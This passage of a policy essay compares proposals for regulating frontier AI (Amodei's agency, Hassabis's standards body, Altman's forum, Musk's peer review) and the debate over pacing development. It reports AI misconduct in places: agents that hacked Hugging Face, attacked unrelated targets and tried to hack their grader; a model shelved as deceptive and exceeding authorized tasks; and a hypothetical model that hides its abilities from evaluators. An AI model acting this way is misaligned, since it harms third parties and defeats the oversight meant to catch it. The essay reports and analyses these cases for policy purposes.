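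The executives' case depends on four claims, though none of them sets it out in quite this form:

- The worst harms from a frontier model would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it.
- Competition punishes a company that spends more on safety than its rivals.
- Outsiders can test models well enough to be useful.
- One national rule is better than many state rules.

### Harm to outsiders

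An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose that a developer worth $300 billion could remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $3 trillion disaster by delaying a release for a month, at a cost of $1 billion. The delay is clearly worthwhile for society because it saves $3 billion in expectation. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so the delay saves its shareholders at most $300 million in expectation, and they do better by releasing the model immediately. A required test avoids this problem because it applies before the disaster.

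The best objection is that AI's benefits, like its harms, fall on outsiders. If developers keep only a small share of the value they create, as Andreessen argues, they already have too little reason to move fast, and regulation reduces it further. But a government can treat the risks and the weak incentive as separate problems. A month spent testing whether a model can help make a pathogen delays the model's benefits by a month, whereas an epidemic can't be undone. Amodei similarly wants tighter rules for frontier models but faster approval for the drugs they help discover, where he worries more about slow regulators than about missed risks. This answer works for short tests aimed at a few dangers, but gets weaker as the delay grows.

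### Competition between developers

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes the industry as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" that is outpacing its understanding of the technology. Two developers might each be willing to spend three more months on safety if the other did the same. But if only one does so, it loses customers, so each is better off skipping the extra work whatever the other does, and they end up with less safety than both wanted. A rule that binds both solves this. Altman has acknowledged that safety measures such as monitoring will make progress slower than it could be, Huamani reported.

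Companies might instead solve the problem by agreement. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. Meta and Nvidia joined although Zuckerberg and Huang oppose new rules, which suggests that voluntary deals can reach companies that would fight a law. But the pledges carry no legal penalty, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that fell behind its rivals could choose a lenient auditor or quit the agreement. Rivals that agree to hold back products may also face antitrust claims, which a statute can rule out.

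A harder problem is that an American law doesn't bind foreign competitors. In August, David Sacks called Amodei's proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for their long lines. He said it would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China, which wouldn't accept the same limits, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Delays would depend mostly on staffing, since the regulator would deal with only a handful of companies. To address competition from China, Amodei proposes tightening controls on chip exports and keeping a lead large enough to allow some caution. Altman and Hassabis hope for international standards, but none of the three has shown that China would go along.

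### What outside testers can find

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the top score on a test, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a developer may change a system the week after it is certified. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) adds that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress toward recursive self-improvement, two of the dangers that worry the companies most.

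Both points are correct, but they are a much stronger objection for loss of control than for dangers such as hacking or weapons. To find out whether a model can hack, a tester may give it a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in. This takes skill, but not the ability to build a frontier model. Governments also know things that companies don't, such as classified intelligence about weapons programs, as OpenAI pointed out in the proposal that Khan reviews.

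Outside tests are better at catching dangerous models than at showing that the rest are safe, because a model that doesn't break into the network may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. Their ability to catch dangerous models is enough to justify requiring them, but a regulator shouldn't treat a pass as proof that a model is safe.

The United States has some experience with such reviews. The Trump administration's voluntary framework can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). His praise is weak evidence, because he had a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

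### National and state rules

A dangerous model is equally dangerous in every state. If each state had to approve releases, the slowest could delay them for the whole country. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law recommends what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts the main features of the California, New York and Illinois laws, adds to them, and overrides state rules on the same risks.

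CSIS, however, describes the states as laboratories for different approaches. The three existing state laws are similar enough that a large developer can probably comply with all of them at little cost. Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but a federal agency may need years to develop its tests, and neither set of rules would work in the meantime.

Anthropic (2026) largely accepts this objection in its *Advanced AI Framework*, the legislative proposal that accompanied Amodei's essay. The proposal would let Congress override state law only after passing federal rules at least as strong as the framework's, and only on the functions those rules cover. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sets much the same condition in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The case for a single national rule is strong for licensing, where conflicting decisions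 would be costly, and weak for disclosure, where a company can send nearly the same report to several states.

### Amodei's agency and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the agency can ground planes already in service. Manufacturers run most of the tests, and the FAA lets some of their employees do part of the checking on its behalf.

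Amodei wants mandatory third-party testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a federal agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

Anthropic's proposed rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to test its own models and publish a summary of the results. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted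 risk reports and the most capable models, then publish a review. The government or a common industry fund could pay for this work. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, officials could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The framework gives the agency less power to block models than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA must approve an airliner before it can fly, but under this framework a model can go on sale unless the agency has found a violation. Axios reported that Amodei wants an agency able to block releases "from Day 1", but Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of options and says they could begin with a lighter version. The agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. One option would make the agency go to court first, and another would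 forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

A company covered by the law couldn't opt out, and its fines would rise with its worldwide revenue. Amodei proposes a coalition of countries, led at first by democracies, that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among members and deny them to everyone else.

The aviation analogy fails in a few places. FAA standards draw on well-understood physics and decades of crash investigations, and frontier AI has nothing comparable. The FAA can also ground every plane of one type, but no agency can recall a model that thieves have copied or that its developer has published for download. Aviation oversight also has flaws that AI regulators could repeat. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people before the FAA grounded the plane, and investigators faulted the agency for leaving too much of the safety work to Boeing. Anthropic's proposed rules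 on evaluator independence would address that weakness if lawmakers kept them.

### Hassabis's standards body and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms and licenses their staff. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that members' fees fund FINRA and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join, so expulsion can end its business.

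Hassabis proposes a similar body under federal supervision, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would provide most of the money, since the body would need enough to hire top researchers and run large tests. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. It would also look for signs of deception in AI agents. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

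The rules would cover any model that scored above set levels on the body's benchmarks, wherever it came from and whether or not its developer had published it openly. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly than counting operations does, but a company might not know until after training whether its model was covered.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily submit models to a U.S.-led oversight body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, but he gives no date for making the tests mandatory. Until then, a company that didn't take part would lose little. Keeping out a foreign model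 that anyone can download would be difficult, and Hassabis doesn't say how the body would do it. He says the body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one can easily threaten its budget, whereas a frontier AI body would depend on about five. The Council on Foreign Relations piece notes that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, a safeguard that Hassabis doesn't mention. It adds that no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret, while an AI testing body would hold many and become a prime target for spies. It recommends that neutral sources fund the writing of standards and that industry money go only into shared testing equipment.

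The plan has since lost its most important part, federal oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted that oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its work with the other two companies. They now hope to launch a body without government oversight by early 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. Nobody has said what powers it would have. Brokers obey FINRA largely because federal law backs its authority, whereas three AI companies can't keep a fourth off the market on their own.

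### Altman's forum and the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors audit records, measure material and install cameras and seals. The agency also helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Its member states fund it. It can't shut down a reactor or stop a weapons program, but it can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

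Altman said in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator*. He developed the idea in the Financial Times on July 1, writing that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", not the AI companies (quoted in Reece, 2026). The forum he proposed would bring together government representatives and independent experts to set standards and analyze models' capabilities and risks. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. He said the forum could also protect against "commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", SiliconANGLE reported. According to Axios, it could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. Neither the SiliconANGLE article nor the Axios one mentions a source of funding or a starting date.

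OpenAI's June blueprint, reproduced by Khan, gives more detail about oversight within the United States. Once CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend fixes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This is much milder than the licensing OpenAI favored in 2023.

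The offer of technology in return for good behavior is the best part of the nuclear analogy, because the IAEA has always combined help with inspection. But the offer is worth little to China, which already has strong models, and Chinese models that anyone can download give other countries an alternative. Inspection is also harder for AI, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a data center. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests building international oversight on computing power, with an agency that harmonizes and monitors national rules. Inspectors could then count chips, though a chip count doesn't show what a model can do. The IAEA also belongs to the UN system and has Russia and China as members, so a forum led by Washington would be a different kind of institution.

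| | Amodei and Anthropic | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator, or a government agency | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Experts in the forum; CAISI within the United States |
| Who pays | Government or a common industry fund | Mostly industry | Forum: none reported; CAISI: Congress |
| Who can block a release | A federal agency, perhaps only through a court | At first nobody; later, failing the tests keeps a model off the US market | Forum: could reportedly limit access to models it considers too dangerous; CAISI: cannot block |
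| From when | Evaluators within six months of enactment; blocking powers for lawmakers to decide | Voluntary at once; mandatory once the tests prove reliable | Forum: no date reported; CAISI: once it has the capacity |
| Those who stay out | Companies pay fines; countries lose access to chips | Little at first; later, loss of the US market | No access to the technology |

### A model that passes but worries an evaluator

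Suppose a model passes every required test, but one evaluator suspects that it recognized the tests and hid what it can do, and she can't prove it.

Under Anthropic's framework, her organization could publish the concern, because confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets and security information but not the company's reputation. If its review found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards, the agency could act despite the passing scores. If her colleagues disagreed and the review found no such risk, the agency would probably have no grounds to act. She would have a better chance of getting it to intervene if she could show that the team had too little time or access, which is a separate ground for intervention.

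Hassabis describes no procedure for dissent. In the voluntary stage, the company could release the model whatever the body concluded, and later, passing the tests would presumably be enough for release. The body would revise its tests about every three months, so her suspicion might lead to a better test for the next model.

Altman's forum could reportedly limit access to a model it considered too dangerous, but probably not because of an unproven suspicion about a model that had passed its tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could include the concern in its findings. The company would have to publish those findings and its response, but could then release the model anyway. Khan thinks this makes a supposedly mandatory evaluation closer to advice.

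None of the plans lets a single evaluator stop a release, which is sensible because that would give the most anxious person on any team a veto. But a written dissent could trigger a short extension for more tests. Khan suggests a time-limited extension if CAISI misses its deadline, and the same mechanism would work here.

### Musk's alternative

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also trains frontier models, called Hassabis's plan "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. He then proposed that competitors review each other's models, in a July 23 interview published as The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). The leading companies would hold a call about safety and security every few weeks, and each would give its rivals a week or two with a new model before release. The government would step in only if a company failed to work on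 a flagged problem, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*. Musk would include Chinese developers and report risks to Washington and Beijing, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

Musk argues that an official without deep technical knowledge will find it "quite difficult" to judge whether a model is ready for release, whereas competitors have the skill and a motive to expose faults. He is right that expertise is scarce in government, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, it has increasingly moved to private companies. The evaluator in the example above might also do better under Musk's plan, since a rival's employee could take her suspicion to two governments without waiting for a board to agree.

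But rivals also have a motive to exaggerate problems to delay a competitor, or to go easy on each other in the hope of gentle treatment in return. American officials who restrict chip exports to China are unlikely to welcome Chinese access to unreleased American models. The plan also still requires competent officials, because someone in government has to decide who is right when one company calls a rival's model dangerous and the rival denies it.

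## Should companies slow down on their own or by law?

The plans that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman published over the summer deal mostly with finished models. Under these plans, a tester examines a model and may delay its release, but the developer can keep training the next one. By September, Amodei wanted models to improve more slowly, and the argument turned to whether companies should slow down on their own or governments should make them.

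### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A company might test a model for three months instead of one, or wait before using it to help build its successor. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as control over when developers in a given country build AI above a specified level of capability.

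A pause temporarily stops some activity, usually training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked developers to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months, and no major developer did. A pause can also depend on test results. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop the related research and notify its rivals, who would stop too. Work would resume once safeguards were in place. They describe voluntary pauses, pauses based on an agreement between companies and pauses required by law, so the choice between pacing and pausing is separate from who decides.

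A ban forbids building a certain kind of system. Signatories of an earlier statement wanted an international ban on superintelligence research until there was scientific consensus that it was safe and the public approved, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. That ban could end, so it would work like a pause of unknown length, whereas the one in the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would be permanent.

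### The July statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

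The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause, only the option of slowing down later. This let people with very different views sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

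Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, accused the signers of "softpedaling" the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed immediately. He has a point about the wording, but far fewer employees of these companies would have signed a statement as blunt as he wanted.

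The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The statement is therefore poor evidence of what most employees think. It matters more because some senior people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

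Amodei was the only head of a large developer among the senior people at the top of the list. Altman, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk don't appear there, and Mowshowitz found Musk's company conspicuously missing altogether. Altman's absence is weak evidence of his views, because he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies.

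### Amodei's September essay

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the improvement of their models now. One reason he gives is that since about the summer, AI has been doing more of the work of building its successors, and progress has become drastically faster. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he doesn't calculate how likely this is.

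He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to people who ask what anyone would do with the time, but he assumes that safety research mainly lacks time. If it mainly lacks ideas, an extra year would reduce the risk less than he hopes.

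His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives an outside team, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes cooperation between rivals difficult.
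3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. That step doesn't slow anything down, but it would let outsiders check whether a company kept a later promise to slow down.

According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Musk both responded favorably to the plan. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, published a policy post in September. OpenAI's endorsement of the July statement had been less urgent than Amodei's essay, since the company said only that AI progress might "at some point in the future" become fast enough to require pacing.

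Dave Karpf, a professor who writes about technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't think the industry can police itself. Amodei cites the government supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because serious government penalties back them up. He is right that an invited evaluator can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. But lawmakers can't set a sensible limit on the pace of AI development without knowing how fast companies are moving, and evaluators could help them find out.

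### The reply from Sacks and Johnson

David Sacks and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that executives who want a slowdown can slow their own companies without a law that binds their competitors. Zuckerberg and Huang, who oppose new rules, would also let each company set its own pace.

Whether this is good advice depends on how competitors would respond. Suppose that companies A and B must each choose whether to slow down or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the value of the result to A and the second is its value to B. That value includes profit and the leaders' own fear of a disaster. **All the numbers are invented.**

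**Racing always pays**

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B slows, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 3, but would have gotten 6 if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in July for the AI companies' situation.

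A promise to slow down won't work here because each company gains by breaking it. If A slows down first, B still does best by racing. An enforceable rule works if the penalty for racing is greater than 2. With a penalty of 3, racing is worth 5 against a company that slows down and 0 against one that races. Slowing down is worth more in each case, so both companies slow down.

**Matching pays**

| | B slows | B races |
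|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The only change is that racing alone is now worth 5 instead of 8, perhaps because the leaders are more afraid of a disaster or expect to win fewer customers. Each company now prefers to slow down if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races.

The problem is now whether A and B trust each other to slow down. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 1 + 5*p* to A and racing is worth 3 + 2*p*, so slowing is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Inspectors could give A that much confidence even if they had no power to punish B. A could also slow down first, and if B could see this and knew that A couldn't quickly reverse it, B would do best to follow.

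Sacks and Johnson's advice works in this case. But if a company always does better by racing, one that followed the advice would fall from 3 to 1 while its competitor rose from 3 to 8, and the public would still face the dangers of a company racing ahead. An executive who sincerely fears the pace could therefore refuse to slow down alone and still ask for a law.

Real companies also make this choice repeatedly. Even if racing is the better choice in any single round, a company that breaks an agreement gains 2 at first, then loses 3 in every later round if its competitor permanently goes back to racing. A voluntary agreement can therefore survive if cheating is easy to detect. It would probably fail if a few months' lead could decide the contest, as it might once AI systems can build much better successors.

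### Which table is closer to the truth?

The July statement can't settle whether companies should slow down on their own or by law, although its signers described intense pressure not to slow down alone. Slowing down alone is the worst outcome in both tables.

In a June essay that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner." But a company that preferred to race whatever its competitors did would have reason to say the same, since it would gain if they believed it and slowed down.

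Support for a binding law doesn't show which of the two cases applies either, because in both tables the companies do better by slowing together than by racing together. An offer to be inspected first is more informative. A company that intends to match others benefits from proving its restraint, while one that intends to race would prefer that only its competitors be inspected. Anthropic's invitation to evaluators is therefore some evidence that it would match a slowdown, but not strong evidence, because admitting a few outsiders is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

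The best evidence would come from how companies respond when a competitor visibly delays. If they lengthen their own tests, matching the delay is probably in their interest, whereas if they bring launches forward to take the competitor's customers, racing probably is. Launch dates alone could mislead, since companies plan launches months ahead, so investigators would also need internal decisions and records of the computing power used for training, both of which embedded evaluators could collect.

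For now, racing usually seems to benefit AI companies. Their shareholders would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and investors have bet heavily on fast growth. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.

A single company can also spoil a voluntary slowdown. If four developers are willing to slow down together but a fifth races regardless, the four must either race too or fall behind. A company could do this without being reckless. Zuckerberg, for example, may think the danger is too small to justify a coordinated slowdown, in which case neither table describes how he sees the choice. A law could bind a company like his and reassure companies that would slow down if they trusted each other. But lawmakers might overestimate the danger and slow everyone down for little benefit.

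### What China changes

A Chinese developer that American law doesn't bind could gain ground if both American companies slow down. If this lowers each American company's payoff by 2, slowing together is worth 4, less than the 5 from racing alone, so each company does better by racing whatever the other does. If it lowers the payoff by 4, slowing together is worth only 2. Both American companies would then be better off if they both raced, and even a perfectly enforced American law requiring them to slow down would leave them worse off.

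How much a slowdown would hurt the United States depends partly on how much Chinese developers learn from American models. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. If China depends heavily on distillation, slowing down would hurt the United States less than the tables suggest.

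Amodei says coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice the American lead, but that lead is currently a matter of months, and he wants an extra year or two. His plan therefore needs either an agreement with Beijing or chip controls strict enough to widen the lead. He is pursuing both. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he backed three bills on chip controls in November and applauded a White House plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline may prevent misunderstandings, but it can't show whether either country is secretly training a stronger model.

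*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more optimistic about domestic rules than international ones, though fairly pessimistic about both. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. Without China's participation, the United States could probably still manage a slowdown of a few months, long enough for more thorough testing but not for the research program Amodei has in mind.

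### What OpenAI did alone

Nolan reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and cut off researchers' access to it. Altman said the incident had also forced the company to pause training.

OpenAI had already promised to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed whether it did. A basic weakness of such promises is that the company that would have to stop also decides whether the condition for stopping has been met.

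In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, who had signed the July statement, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

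This is the best recent evidence for Sacks and Johnson's position, since OpenAI shelved a model when no law required it to. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so Huang's argument about market pressure could explain the decision too. Shelving a model also isn't the same as slowing development, and customers had only a short wait before OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

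### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included a promise to pause training if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, they will set the pace and it will be less able to do safety research at the frontier. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* calls this argument serious but says it exposes the limits of voluntary commitments.

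Both tables support Anthropic's reasoning if its competitors were going to race anyway. The timing is still uncomfortable, because the company withdrew the promise about two months before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that led Amodei to conclude that the risks he had predicted had arrived. Outsiders can reasonably give less weight to Anthropic's later promises because it dropped this one.

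Those later promises are smaller. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed some training. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step.

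In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that it takes six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous systems, in which case the waiting periods would total only 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström, who wants the car to stop, first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 km/h is more accurate.

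He is right that 84 days is very little time to solve a hard research problem. But the rule at least applies to the most worrying step, using a new model to build a better one, and evaluators could check whether Anthropic follows it. A legislature could later require a longer wait from every developer.

Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable," though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In June the company had said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are compatible if Amodei wants the option but doesn't think anyone should use it now, but they leave unclear what would make him use it.

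Other companies have promised to let outsiders check their work, but have not promised to slow down. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The December promise to hire auditors is more specific, but a company can get an excellent audit of its controls while developing AI as fast as it can.

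Amodei now wants a law to do what these promises can't. His November outline calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over carelessness. The speed limit is the hardest part to write, because lawmakers would have to define how much help from AI counts as full self-improvement.

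### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic AI risks, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause.

The signers range from safety researchers to accelerationists, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24 in its newsletter *AISN #86*. The signers probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. A safety researcher may want it to halt its work, while an accelerationist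 may mainly want it to stop asking for rules.

The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, since a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would sensibly race while asking for a law. But that reasoning justifies only keeping up with competitors, not trying to get ahead of them. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race. A leader can slow down somewhat without falling behind. If companies do best by matching what their competitors do, a leader is also in the best position to slow down first and see whether the others follow.

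In his November essay, published after the statement, Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top." He argues that Anthropic can show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and that competition for employees and customers then pushes other companies to adopt those practices. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and admits it has made many mistakes. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks it gives Anthropic more influence over its competitors.

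Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could also set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work somewhat, but less well. They therefore disagree largely about how much influence Anthropic would lose by giving up first place, and whether that influence makes up for the faster race. Amodei's evidence is that other companies become more interested in a safety practice after a few job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. This may well be true of practices that require little sacrifice, but it doesn't show that competitors would copy a delay that requires much more.

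## Leaders who fit neither group

Safety researchers and accelerationists could sign the same statement against Anthropic because they agreed about the company, though they agreed on little else. Most accounts put the two groups at opposite ends of a spectrum. In Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), for example, Eric Levitz describes one that runs from accelerationists to "doomers", who expect AI to cause human extinction unless someone radically constrains it. He places AI companies in between, with OpenAI, Meta and Google closer to the accelerationists than Anthropic is.

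Two events in July 2026 are hard to fit on that line, because OpenAI sided with Nvidia in one and with Anthropic in the other. On July 24, Jensen Huang of Nvidia rallied OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft behind a letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anthropic was not among them. Four days later, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition for tools to slow AI development.

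### Three meanings of "the middle"

People who call a leader "moderate" or "in the middle" may mean any of three things:

- **Moderates** want weaker rules. They might accept a transparency law but not licensing.
- **Conditional supporters** accept strong rules, but only on certain terms, such as a single national standard.
- **Uncommitted leaders** haven't said what rules they want, even if they talk about the risks often.

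Suppose Congress votes on a bill that requires a license for every frontier model and leaves state laws in force. A moderate opposes it because they consider licensing too strong, and a conditional supporter opposes it because they insist on one national standard. If the sponsors add a clause overriding state law, the conditional supporter backs the bill but the moderate still opposes it. Nobody can predict how an uncommitted leader would respond to either version.

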